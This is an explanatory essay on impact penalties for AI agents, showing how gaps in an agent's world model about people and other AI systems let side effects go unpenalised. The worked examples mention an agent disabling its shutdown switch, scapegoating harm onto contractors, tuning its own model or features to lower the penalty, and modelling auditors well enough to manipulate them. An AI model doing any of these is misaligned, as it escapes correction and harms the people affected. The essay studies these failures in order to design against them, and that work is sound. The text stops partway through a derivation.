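# Measuring an AI agent's impact with its own world model: blind spots about people and other AI systems

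## What an impact penalty is and where predictions of other agents enter it

An impact penalty is an amount that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's task score, in proportion to how much the agent's action is likely to change the world. It is meant to discourage side effects, which are changes that the task did not call for and the designer did not think to forbid. The idea was formalized in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high total numerical reward. The penalty is usually computed with the agent's own world model, the part of the agent that predicts what will follow from each available action. People and other AI systems react to what an agent does, and their reactions have further consequences. The penalty includes those consequences only as far as the world model predicts the reactions.

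*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates side effects with a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to list every such harm. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment effectively gives no weight to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can justify a big disruption elsewhere. Penalising change in general avoids the need for a list. There is some reason to expect this to work, because the present state of an environment often reflects what people want, so an arbitrary change is more likely to be for the worse.

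Amodei and colleagues treated change as a stand-in for harm to the interests of others, so they saw no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. The direct approach would be to give the agent a model of all the other agents around it, including people, and check its actions against their interests. In 2016 they thought practical systems were a long way from having such a rich model. An impact penalty only partly avoids the need for one, because working out what an action changes already requires predicting how other people will respond.

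### The general form

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write most of the published proposals as

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d\big(s_t,\ b(s_0, s_{t-1}, t)\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time step $t$, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the reward the designer wrote down. The baseline $b$ is the state the world would have reached under some default course of action, starting from either the initial state $s_0$ or the previous state $s_{t-1}$. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two states into a number, and $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of deviation.

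With a good $\lambda$, the penalty outweighs the few seconds a robot saves by walking through a vase, but not the reward for making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. If $\lambda$ is too large, the agent does nothing, and if it is too small, the penalty has no useful effect. Designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that this can take the agent straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour.

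### Baselines and rollouts

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues tested it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), using a small grid world where a dish of sushi travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person. The agent has to reach a goal square, and knocking the dish off the belt on the way takes no extra steps. If the person eats the sushi, that is an irreversible change from the starting state. With this baseline, two of the three deviation measures they tried led the agent to take the dish away. This is an example of clinginess, in which an agent stops others from changing the world because their changes count against it.

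The inaction baseline avoids this by asking what the world would look like if the agent had done nothing since the start:

$$b = T(s_t \mid s_0, \pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

$T$ is the distribution over states at time $t$ when the agent follows a policy of doing nothing from $s_0$ onwards. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017), by Armstrong and Levinstein, has a stricter version, a probability distribution over worlds in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. Under an inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi either way, and in the experiment every penalty that used such a baseline came close to the best possible performance.

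It has its own fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the inaction baseline the vase is broken, so once the agent has collected the reward it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back. The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive by branching off from the previous state:

$$b = T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

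Each action now counts once, against doing nothing at that moment. (Doing nothing is not always a harmless default. For an agent driving along a winding road it means a crash, and the agent then pays nothing for spilling coffee in the car, since the coffee spills in the crash as well.)

Comparing the two states right after the action would miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later, by then the baseline already includes the broken vase. Designers therefore compare two rollouts, or predicted sequences of future states. One starts from the state after the action and the other from the baseline state, and the agent does nothing further in either. Lindner and colleagues note that a rollout needs a simulator or a model of the environment.

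### Two deviation measures

Relative reachability penalises the loss of options. Write $R(x; y)$ for how readily the agent could get from state $x$ to state $y$ if it tried its best, on a scale from 0 to 1. For each of the $N$ possible states $y$, the loss is the amount by which $y$ has become harder to reach from the current state $s_t$ than from the baseline state $b$, or zero if it has not. The measure is the average loss:

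$$d_{RR}(s_t, b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \max\big(0,\ R(b; y) - R(s_t; y)\big)$$

Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed, replaces states with a set of $M$ auxiliary goals, each of them a reward function that the agent is not actually pursuing. With $V_r(s)$ as the most reward of kind $r$ that the agent could collect from state $s$, the measure is

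$$d_{AU}(s_t, b) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{r} \big|V_r(s_t) - V_r(b)\big|$$

Because of the absolute value, gains count as well as losses, so an agent that makes itself more powerful also pays.

In Turner's worked example, an agent stands between a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can do nothing, knock the bucket over (which paints the neighbouring square) or enter the closet. The four auxiliary goals are that the square is painted, that it is unpainted, that the agent is in the closet and that it is outside. If the agent does nothing, all four stay attainable at value 1. Knocking over the bucket rules out only the unpainted square, so the penalty is $(0 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 1/4$. Turner divides this by a unit of impact, the penalty for some trivial reference action, which is 0.5 in this example, to get a scaled penalty of $1/2$. Painting the square is the agent's task and earns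 1, so knocking over the bucket scores $1/2$ in total. Entering the closet rules out two goals and earns nothing, so it scores $-1$. Doing nothing scores 0, so the agent paints the square and then stops.

### Where other agents enter the calculation

Nobody but the agent acts in the paint example. In most real settings somebody does, and the formulas have no symbol for them. The usual formalism, a Markov decision process, has one agent and a transition function $p(s' \mid s, a)$: the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. Everyone else is somewhere inside $p$. One way to make them visible is to split the transition by the reaction $h$ of another agent:

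$$p(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_h q(h \mid s, a)\; p(s' \mid s, a, h)$$

The factor $q$ is the forecast of how the other agent will react, and any part of the penalty that uses $p$ also uses $q$.

Suppose an office scheduling agent moves a weekly team meeting from 10:00 to 8:30 because a room is free then. One colleague takes a child to school at that time, so she gives up her place on the project. Another colleague's AI assistant registers the new time and exchanges his train ticket for a non-refundable one. Both are delegated effects, which are consequences of the agent's action that come about through the choice of a person or another AI system.

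Predictions of other agents enter the penalty in three places. The baseline requires a forecast of what the office would have done if the agent had left the calendar alone, since someone might have moved the meeting anyway. The rollout after the action requires a forecast of how people and their assistants respond to the new time, and it has to run long enough for them to respond. The values of the auxiliary goals also depend on forecasts, which are easier to overlook. If one auxiliary goal is a finished project report, $V_r$ depends on whether the colleague would hand over her figures if asked, even though the agent has no plan to bring this about.

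Impact is a difference between two predictions, so $q$ has to predict how a person's behaviour changes when the agent's action changes. Suppose the model has learned how often colleagues leave projects, but its forecast does not depend on what the agent does to the calendar. Then a given colleague is exactly as likely to leave in the rollout as in the baseline, and her departure cancels in the subtraction. It adds nothing to the penalty, even if the model is right about how often colleagues leave on average.

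Suppose there are ten auxiliary goals, each worth 1 while the colleague stays, and three become unattainable if she leaves. She certainly stays if the meeting isn't moved, and leaves with probability 0.6 if it is. An accurate model gives moving the meeting a penalty of $3 \times 0.6 / 10 = 0.18$. A model that predicts calendar entries but not how people react to them gives a penalty of 0, since anyone can move the meeting back. If the new slot is worth 0.1 to the task and $\lambda = 1$, an agent with the accurate model leaves the meeting where it is ($0.1 - 0.18 < 0$), while an agent with the calendar model moves it.

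The second model has a blind spot, which is another agent's reaction that the world model leaves out or averages away. The effects of that reaction are therefore missing from the penalty. The 0 is the reported penalty, which the agent's own model computes. Even a carefully designed model can have blind spots. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model does not have to capture every aspect of the environment, and Lindner and colleagues give a case where less detail is better: an agent that forecasts demand for an online shop should use broad aggregates rather than model each potential customer. But those aggregates can leave out the one customer whose reaction matters.

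In another of Turner's examples, the penalty depends explicitly on a forecast about a person. A human may switch the agent off, and the agent can disable the switch. The agent has three auxiliary goals, one for standing in each of three squares, and a shutdown makes all of them unattainable. If the agent puts the chance of a shutdown at 95%, disabling the switch changes each value by 0.95. The penalty is then 0.95, or 1.9 after scaling, which is more than the task's maximum reward. If the agent puts the chance at 0.1%, the scaled penalty for the same act falls to 0.002. But the low forecast also removes most of the motive, because an agent that expects no shutdown gains little by preventing one. The scheduling agent's motive doesn't depend on its forecast in this way, because it benefits from the early slot whatever the colleague does.

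The grid-world results leave this dependence largely untested. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the hungry person in their sushi experiment eats whatever reaches the end of the belt. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the choice of baseline when the forecast of the other agent is correct, but it doesn't show what happens when that forecast is wrong.

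### Penalties without an explicit world model

AUP still depends on predictions of other agents if the designer drops the world model. The agent can instead learn from experience how much reward of each kind tends to follow an action in a given state, and compute AUP from differences between those learned values. Each value is an average over everything that followed the action in training, including what people did. The average leaves out any reaction that never occurred in training, and a rare reaction barely changes it. These implicit predictions are harder to audit than a world model's because each learned value is a single number, with no separate prediction about people to check.

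*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* notes that even a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its actions, can count as implicitly containing a world model. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that performs within a fixed margin of the optimum on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and it gives an algorithm for recovering that model from the policy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, although the recovered model is then less accurate. These results should encourage anyone who wants to inspect an agent's predictions about people. But the model's accuracy depends on the range and difficulty of the goals the agent has mastered, and the guarantee seems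 unlikely to cover a human reaction that none of those goals depends on.

### The world-model problem

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) divide the design of a low-impact agent into three problems. The baseline problem is choosing a default world for comparison, and the impact measure problem is deciding which differences count. The world model problem arises because nearly every action has vast effects that nobody can foresee. Lifting a finger can alter the weather, which can delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. An agent held responsible for all these effects could not act, so Naiff and Goel want it to consider only the predictable impact of its actions.

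That restriction is reasonable, but it allows blind spots. A better model would have foreseen a colleague leaving because of a school run, even if it could not have foreseen the weather. The penalty nevertheless leaves out both effects that no one could predict and effects that this particular model fails to predict.

Naiff and Goel stress that the agent uses its own imperfect model to estimate both the baseline and the deviation from it. They see two difficulties with this: the agent's measure of impact may drift away from what people mean by impact as it learns more, and the agent may have an incentive to alter its model to lower the penalty. To their knowledge, the literature on both difficulties was lacking, though they considered them as important as the other two problems. They suggested restating the existing penalties for an agent that sees only part of the world and has an imperfect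 model of it, then testing them in toy environments built on those assumptions.

Some work since then has moved in this direction. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, computes AUP from the agent's beliefs. Let $b$ be the probabilities that an assistant assigns to the possible states before it acts, and $b'$ those it assigns after it has acted and received the human's reply. With $k$ auxiliary goals $u^{(i)}$, the penalty is

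$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big| \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \sim b'}\big[u^{(i)}(S)\big] \Big|$$

A human is thus explicitly part of the calculation, but can only let the assistant proceed or switch it off. Inaction leaves the world unchanged by definition, so the baseline requires no forecast of anyone. Nayebi also bounds the probability of a safety failure by a constant times $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{ctrl}}$ is the planner's shortfall and $\varepsilon_{\text{model}}$ is the largest error in the learned objective. The bound takes that error as given. How large it is for people's reactions depends on training data and generalisation, which Nayebi names as the remaining challenge.

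Other designs change the source of the values. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises differences between the imagined value of acting and of not acting. Its agent also has a theory of mind, a capacity to represent what others want or believe. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the agent's values with scores from separate evaluators, which must then foresee how others will react. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents at evaluation time, for instance by letting a second language model imitate the tools.

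General work on world models comes closer to this problem, though it is not about impact penalties. *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?* (2026) scores a model on whether it predicts the right difference in outcome when the first action of a sequence changes, which is the quantity an impact penalty needs. The paper suggests scoring robot states and object states separately; a score for people would need a simulator in which people react realistically. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) shows that a model can be exact on everything an agent does in deployment and still be wrong about actions the agent never tried. It also shows that deployment records, however long, do not establish how much the model contributes to poor results. Impact penalties are vulnerable to this problem because they always compare an action with an alternative the agent does not take.

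For someone who has to build or audit an impact penalty, the work that remains falls into steps, roughly in this order:

1. Choose how the world model represents people and other AI systems, since it cannot predict a reaction that it has no means of representing.
2. Decide which delegated effects to charge to the agent. Charging all of them invites clinginess, and charging none lets the agent act through others, including subagents that it builds itself.
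3. Find out why a trained model leaves reactions out.
4. Test the model's predictions of people and AI systems against what they actually do.
5. Work out whether the agent scores higher if it stays ignorant of a reaction.
6. Test whether the agent in fact avoids finding out.
7. If ignorance pays, change the penalty until it does not.

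## Choosing how the world model represents people and other AI systems

The forecast $q(h \mid s, a)$ of how another agent will react can be anything from a fixed number to a simulation of a person's reasoning. From coarse to fine, the main options are:

1. a background model, whose forecast is the same whatever the AI agent does
2. an average model, which has one typical response to each kind of action
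3. a responsive model, whose forecast depends on who the other agent is and on exactly what the AI agent says or does
4. a goal-directed model, which works out the response from what the other agent wants
5. a recursive model, in which the other agent has its own model of the AI agent

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks learning algorithms on a similar scale, by how they cope with others who change their behaviour. An algorithm can ignore the change, forget old observations, prepare for one particular type of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, or assume that the opponent is modelling it in turn. The scale is about earning reward, but for an impact penalty the important difference between levels is which side effects each one leaves out.

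### A part by Friday

Suppose a maintenance agent needs a spare part by Friday. It can fetch the part itself, which is worth 4 to the task and carries a penalty of 1.5 because it ties up the site's only van. Or it can message a contractor to get the part "by Friday, whatever it takes". That is worth 5 because the contractor is more likely to get the part in time. But he might strip another customer's machine to get it, which is a side effect of size 10 on the penalty's scale. The chance that he does this is 0.02 if he hears nothing from the agent and 0.30 if he gets the message.

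With $\lambda = 1$, fetching the part scores $4 - 1.5 = 2.5$. If the agent's model puts the chance of a stripped machine after the message at $\hat p$, the reported penalty for the message is $10 \times (\hat p - 0.02)$. Three of the models give these results:

| World model | Estimate $\hat p$ | Reported penalty | Score for the message | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.02 | 0 | 5.0 | sends the message |
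| Average | 0.05 | 0.3 | 4.7 | sends the message |
| Responsive | 0.30 | 2.8 | 2.2 | fetches the part |

The agent delegates whenever $5 - 10(\hat p - 0.02) > 2.5$, that is, when its estimate $\hat p$ is below 0.27. The model doesn't have to be precise, because an estimate of 0.28 or 0.60 leads to the same choice as the correct 0.30. But even if the average model's estimate were five times as high, at 0.25, the agent would still send the message.

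A designer might hope to make up for a poor estimate with a larger $\lambda$. For a general $\lambda$, the agent prefers the message to fetching the part if

$$5 - 10\lambda(\hat p - 0.02) > 4 - 1.5\lambda, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad \hat p < 0.17 + \frac{0.1}{\lambda}$$

The threshold never falls below 0.17, so no value of $\lambda$ makes an agent with the average model prefer to fetch the part. A larger $\lambda$ makes the problem worse, because it increases the penalty for fetching, whose effects the model predicts well, and barely increases the penalty for sending the message. At $\lambda = 4$, fetching scores $-2$ and the message still scores 3.8.

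This also undermines the usual way of tuning $\lambda$, which is to start high and lower it. With an accurate model, fetching the part becomes worthwhile at about $\lambda = 2.7$ and sending the message only at about 1.8, so the designer sees the agent fetch the part and can stop there. With the average model, sending the message becomes worthwhile at about $\lambda = 16.7$, long before fetching does, so the first useful thing the agent does is send the harmful message.

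### What each level misses and what it costs

A background model misses every delegated effect. It still includes what people do of their own accord, which is good enough for somebody like the hungry person in the sushi experiment, who eats whatever reaches him. It is also cheap, because it needs only a record of what people usually do. An early version is fictitious play, a method from 1951 that Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe: each player in a game models the other player's strategy as the frequencies of his past moves. (In the contractor example, an agent with a background model can still value the message at 5 if messages to the contractor have earned it reward before. That knowledge doesn't have to be in the world model.)

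A background model can fail even when the other party follows a fixed policy, because a fixed policy can still respond to what others do. Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, always follows the same rule of cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. If its partner has always cooperated, it has too, so a model based on frequencies forecasts more cooperation even after the partner betrays it, when Tit-for-Tat is certain to retaliate. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain the standard result that methods designed for a single agent are sufficient if everyone else follows a fixed policy. Those methods do work here if the state includes the partner's last move. Likewise, a model of the contractor has to include the message he received.

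The average model does distinguish between sending an order and sending none, but it predicts the same outcome for every order. Suppose one order in nine tells the contractor to do whatever it takes, with a 0.30 chance that he strips a machine, and the chance is 0.02 for each of the other eight. The model then predicts a chance of about 0.05 for every order. About 5% of orders do end with a stripped machine, so a check of overall frequencies would find nothing wrong. Yet the model slightly overestimates the risk for eight orders and greatly underestimates it for the ninth. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, argues more generally that predictions affect safety through the decisions they feed into, and that generic accuracy alone does not establish that a result is relevant to a safety claim.

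An average model pools data from many people and many messages, so it can learn from a few observations of each. This is reasonable if the agent's messages are similar. However, the model misses delegated effects that depend on a message's wording, and it does not distinguish a careful contractor from a reckless one.

A responsive model can represent both. Its forecast has the form $q(h \mid s, a, H)$, where $H$ is the history of what the agent and the contractor have said and done. But its training data must include responses to enough different messages for it to learn that "whatever it takes" makes a difference. It also needs information about the factors that the contractor's decisions depend on. Albrecht and Stone warn that a model's predictions can be very unreliable if relevant factors are missing from its input and it cannot reconstruct them from the history. If the contractor strips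 machines only when his supplier is closed, a model without the supplier's opening hours will treat the stripping as random.

Modelling another agent can also take a lot of computation. One way to represent the agent is as a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of internal states as it receives inputs. Learning such an automaton from behaviour is NP-complete, even approximately, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. A responsive model with fixed parameters also doesn't account for changes in the person. For example, a contractor who discovers that nobody checks the idle machines may respond quite differently to the same words next month.

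Goal-directed models are useful for predicting responses to messages that nobody has sent before. If the agent writes "I don't want to hear about this part again", there may be no record of how the contractor responds, but the agent can still forecast his response from a model of what he wants (the fee, and repeat business). One method in Albrecht and Stone starts from a list of possible goals and keeps those whose best plans contain the actions observed so far, in the same order. A later version assigns each goal a probability, based on how much less efficient it would be to pursue that goal in a way that fits the observed actions.

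These methods assume that people plan well, so they miss the side effects of mistakes. For example, they would miss a contractor driving through the night and crashing, because that isn't the best plan for any of his goals. The number of possible plans can also grow exponentially with the complexity of the actions. Even when a method finds the right plan, the plan often doesn't specify which step comes next or how likely it is, and calculating an impact penalty requires that probability.

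Another source of doubt is the other agent's own world model. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which set of actions an AI system might take, given that its behaviour does not fully reveal what it believes about its environment. The same difficulty arises with people. Two contractors may have behaved identically on every earlier job, even though one thinks the idle machine is scrap and the other knows that a customer will need it on Monday. A model that accounts for this uncertainty gives a range for $\hat p$, and the designer has to decide which end of the range to use.

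The upper end is the safer choice. Naiff and Goel point out that overestimating an action's impact makes the agent somewhat less useful, whereas underestimating it can let a harmful action through. But this caution can make the agent nearly useless around people. If the model always predicts that the contractor will do the worst thing he can, $\hat p = 1$ and the penalty is 9.8 for any message, even a polite one.

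A recursive model adds the contractor's beliefs about the agent. Suppose he knows that the agent cancels any order he hasn't confirmed by noon on Wednesday. He confirms before he has found the part, and is then under pressure to get it. A model that assumes he doesn't know about the agent's habit won't predict this. Most methods for recognising people's plans have the same limitation. According to Albrecht and Stone, the vast majority assume that the modelled agent doesn't know it is being modelled. Recursive models also need the most computation, since predicting the contractor now requires predicting his prediction of the agent, and there is no obvious depth at which to stop.

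Language models may have made part of this easier. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates the environments in which other AI agents work. The model writes out its reasoning before each prediction. In one setting, it simulates a search engine and has the answer that the searching agent is trying to find. When a query is unrelated to the answer, the model reasons explicitly that its results must not give the answer away. This is some evidence that a world model can keep track of what another agent knows, but it doesn't show that the model would be good at forecasting what a contractor will do under pressure, which is a different task.

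### When the other agent is an AI system

A designer can use any of the five levels to represent another AI system, but two difficulties are more serious than they are with people. An operator can replace the system overnight. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues distinguish slow adaptation, where an opponent's strategy changes only a little from round to round, from abrupt adaptation, where it can change by any amount. A model updated gradually on recent behaviour can follow only slow adaptation.

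AI systems are also more likely to react alike than people are. Suppose the agent messages two purchasing assistants, each with a 0.30 chance of stripping a machine. If their choices are independent, the chance that both do it is 0.09. If they are copies of one system and see the same messages, it may be close to 0.30. The expected number of stripped machines is 0.6 either way. But if the customer can manage without one machine but not without two, treating the copies' choices as independent makes the penalty less than a third of what it should be.

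*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* describes a case in which designers deliberately make two AIs ignore each other. Alice and Bob have to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, and each supplies one coordinate. Alice's objective covers only the case where Bob is switched off. The laser would then miss whatever she does, so her coordinate counts as low-impact. Bob's coordinate counts as low-impact for the same reason, yet together they deflect the asteroid. The designers want this large effect, but the same calculation would also leave out a harmful joint effect between two agents that ignore each other by accident. The paper lists large combined impacts from individually low-impact AIs among the known issues. The scheme also breaks down if the AIs can move around and notice each other, because each would then see that the other is switched on, which its objective assumes is false.

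### Which reactions a model can safely merge

Even a detailed model can't track everything, so it treats some different reactions as the same. Reward-seeking systems have a natural rule for deciding which differences to ignore. The framework of Hernandez-Leal and colleagues includes an influence function, which groups beliefs about other agents if they call for the same best response. The agent loses no reward by ignoring differences within a group.

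It can lose the whole penalty, though. One contractor orders the part by courier and another strips a machine, and both deliver on Friday. For the task, the agent's best response to either is to send the message, so the rule puts them in one group. The penalty depends on exactly that difference. A designer who compresses the model therefore has to keep apart any reactions with different side effects, even if they make no difference to the task. (A model trained only on task reward has little reason to do this.)

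The penalty formula doesn't show when the world model leaves something out. Arbital's *Low impact* proposes that an impact measure should apply to whatever class of model the AI uses, including rough ones that resemble chess moves or blocks in a grid, so that developers can watch low-impact behaviour at early stages. But such a measure also gives a number for a background model, and a 0 from a model that omits the contractor looks the same as a 0 from a model that includes him and predicts no effect.

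### The case for coarse features

The best-known argument for leaving detail out comes from *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. To keep the penalty from counting the endless trivial effects of any action, Armstrong and Levinstein propose to describe each world $w$ by a vector $V_w$ of chosen variables, and to treat worlds with the same vector as equivalent. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $X$ is the event that the AI is switched on, one possible penalty is

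$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

They want millions or billions of variables, so diverse that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

This argument supports describing outcomes coarsely, but it doesn't settle how finely to model the people who bring them about. An agent can use a detailed model of the contractor to predict a single rough variable, such as the number of machines out of service in the district. The reverse combination fails because, with a background model of the contractor, the penalty is 0 even for a billion variables if the message could affect them only through him.

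However, coarse outcomes miss small-scale damage, since one stripped machine will not show up in air pressure or stock prices. Naiff and Goel accept loose features as long as they change along with something people care about. That suggests adding variables close to the people the agent deals with, such as complaints and missed deliveries. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* is mainly concerned with an AI that tries to take over, and its proposal suits that case better than damage on the scale of one customer.

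In the same paper, Armstrong and Levinstein argue that weak prediction has an advantage. If the AI has difficulty predicting an outcome, the probabilities it assigns with and without itself switched on will be closer together, which helps to separate small inadvertent effects from large deliberate ones. They are partly right, since an agent can hardly aim at an outcome it cannot predict. But the maintenance agent's aim is to get the part, and the stripped machine is the kind of inadvertent effect that an impact penalty should prevent. The average model puts the two probabilities close together, at 0.05 and 0.02, so the effect nearly disappears from the penalty.

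Their own example of an effect through a person makes a model's ignorance look more acceptable. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who votes for Alice over Bob partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and his vote decides the election. They argue that this should count as low impact, since all sorts of minor events could have swung such a close vote. The contractor's case is different because a reasonable model can foresee that the message makes the side effect fifteen times as likely. But the exemption for the breakfast still depends on how good the model is, because an agent that could predict the voter's response to apricots would have to treat breakfast as a way of choosing the winner.

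Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest leaving the content of the AI's message out of the penalty, so that the AI can do some good. The penalty then compares the world with one in which a random process happened to produce the same message. For the maintenance agent this gives $10 \times (0.30 - 0.30) = 0$, the same as the background model, because the contractor reads the same words in both worlds. They warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous, so this approach only makes sense if something other than the penalty checks the message.

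Lindner and colleagues consider an agent at the other extreme, which foresees even chaotic effects in detail. The penalty for every action is then so large that the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers $\lambda$ until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent real harm, because it doesn't distinguish harm from chaotic change. This is a particular problem if it affects typical actions, which an agent needs for many different tasks. Sending a message is a very typical action for an agent that works with people.

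They do not recommend a weaker model, because predicting consequences is fundamental to avoiding side effects. Coarser features help only in part, since a chaotic change can be large enough to show up in them too. They prefer to compare probabilities rather than single predicted courses of events, an idea they trace to Armstrong and Levinstein. Suppose the contractor picks one of two equally quick roads at random. Two simulated days, one with the message and one without, will differ in the road half the time, and the agent is penalized for a difference it did not cause. But the probability of each road is 0.5 in both cases, so a penalty on probabilities is zero for the road and still 2.8 for the machine. In 2021 they knew of no impact penalty that worked this way. For delegated effects this looks better than coarsening the model, because it removes the random differences but still counts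 the contractor's reaction.

They also object that the designer may lose control of coarse features. An advanced agent might change its own features to predict better, and nobody could then rely on the level of detail the designer chose. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* describes a related weakness. If the penalty depends on how the system processes its inputs before they reach the probability model, a change in that processing can change what the penalty means. For example, a routine that reduces each message to a recipient and an order number would delete the words "whatever it takes" before they reached the model of the contractor. An audit therefore has to cover the model's inputs as well as the model.

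### The case against modelling people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant give reasons to keep people out of the model altogether and call for more research on safe AI without human models. The term covers models of what people want or approve of, as well as models of how they think and behave.

"Thoughts on Human Models" gives one reason to avoid modelling people: it makes audits less independent. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transit network, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the system has no model of people, a design that looks good to the inspectors is probably good. If it has one, it may have found a design that suits their judgement better than the city's needs. The post compares this to a student who prepares for an exam with past papers, which makes a high score weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

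Another reason is the risk from bugs. They write that human modelling "is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system could turn modelling into manipulation. They also mention less immediate worries, such as the possibility that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might suffer. They do not consider their arguments decisive.

The arguments about audits and manipulation both apply to the maintenance agent. A responsive model that predicts what the contractor will do after reading "whatever it takes" can also predict which wording would push him hardest. It could also predict how the person who audits the agent's messages will respond to them. A designer could try to model only the people whom the agent affects and exclude all data about the auditors. It is doubtful that this would work well, because much of what the model learns about contractors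 who read messages probably holds for auditors who read them.

Giving up human models has an obvious drawback for an impact penalty, because the reported penalty for the message is then 0. Kumar and Garrabrant list impact measures among the approaches that do not rely on human modelling, and the formulas have no term for people. But Kumar and Garrabrant add that impact measures make most sense for agents that operate directly in the real world, and that such agents are likely to require human modelling.

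They also think that designers should decide this early, because human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all. The contractor example supports this. An agent that knew nothing about people would not know that a message to a contractor produces a spare part, so it would fetch the part itself, as the agent with the accurate model does. The harmful choice comes from a partial model, where the agent knows enough about the contractor to expect the part but not enough to expect the damage.

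It is hard to stay at the safe end, where the agent has no human model, because even abstract tasks carry some information about the people who set them, as Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge. An agent that only plans cutting paths for a machine in a sealed workshop may come close enough for a background model to be adequate. A background model is not adequate for an agent that sends messages. The example suggests that, at minimum, the penalty for such an agent should use a model of a person at least as detailed as the one the agent uses, explicitly or through learned values, to estimate what that person will do for the task.

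## Deciding which effects through others to charge to the agent

Even with a perfect forecast of everyone's reactions, an impact penalty needs a rule about whose effects count. When the scheduling agent moves the meeting and a colleague leaves the project, the agent's action led to her departure, but she made the decision. If the agent is penalized for her decision, it has a reason to interfere with it, a problem called clinginess. Without that penalty, the agent may turn to scapegoating, which is getting others to do what it would be penalized for doing itself. In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner (2018) looked for a rule that avoids both problems.

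### Turner's counterfactuals

Turner's setting is a game between a machine and a person, who can represent everyone else. Each player acts or does nothing on every turn and sees what the other did on earlier turns. $\text{effects}(h, m)$ is the set of immediate and delayed side effects that follow when the person uses policy $h$ and the machine uses policy $m$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing.

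The naive counterfactual charges the machine for everything that would not have happened if it had done nothing:

$$\text{effects}(h, m) \setminus \text{effects}(h, \varnothing)$$

This method works in a game with one turn, because the person has no time to respond. In a longer game, it also charges the agent for the person's responses. For example, it charges the scheduling agent the full 0.18 for moving the meeting, because the agent's colleague would have stayed if the meeting had not been moved.

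Turner objects that this ignores the person's right to change his mind in response to the machine. His next rule holds the reaction fixed. In the baseline the machine does nothing, but the person behaves as if he had seen it carry out its plan. With $h_m$ for that behaviour, the machine pays for

$$\text{effects}(h, m) \setminus \text{effects}(h_m, \varnothing)$$

In the office example, this gives a strange baseline in which the colleague leaves even though the meeting stays at 10:00. But her departure now happens in both worlds, so it adds nothing to the agent's measured impact.

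The fixed-reaction rule fails when the machine's action is what makes the person's action possible. Suppose the machine pushes a vase to the left, bringing it within reach of a person who then decides to break it. In the baseline, he tries to break the vase but can't reach it, so it stays intact and the machine is still penalized for his decision.

Turner's final version is the iterative rule. For each step $t$ of the plan, the machine simulates following the plan through step $t$ and then stopping, and compares this with stopping one step earlier. The rule penalizes side effects that appear only in the longer simulation, provided that they also occur at the same time in the actual outcome. Turner added this condition because a machine might push a vase off a table and then catch it. The vase breaks in the simulation that stops after the push, but not in the full plan.

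The answer depends on what the person is reacting to inside the simulations. Let $m_t$ be the plan cut off after step $t$, and $h_t$ the person's response to it. The machine escapes the charge for the broken vase if the comparison at each step is

$$\text{effects}(h_{t-1}, m_t) \setminus \text{effects}(h_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$$

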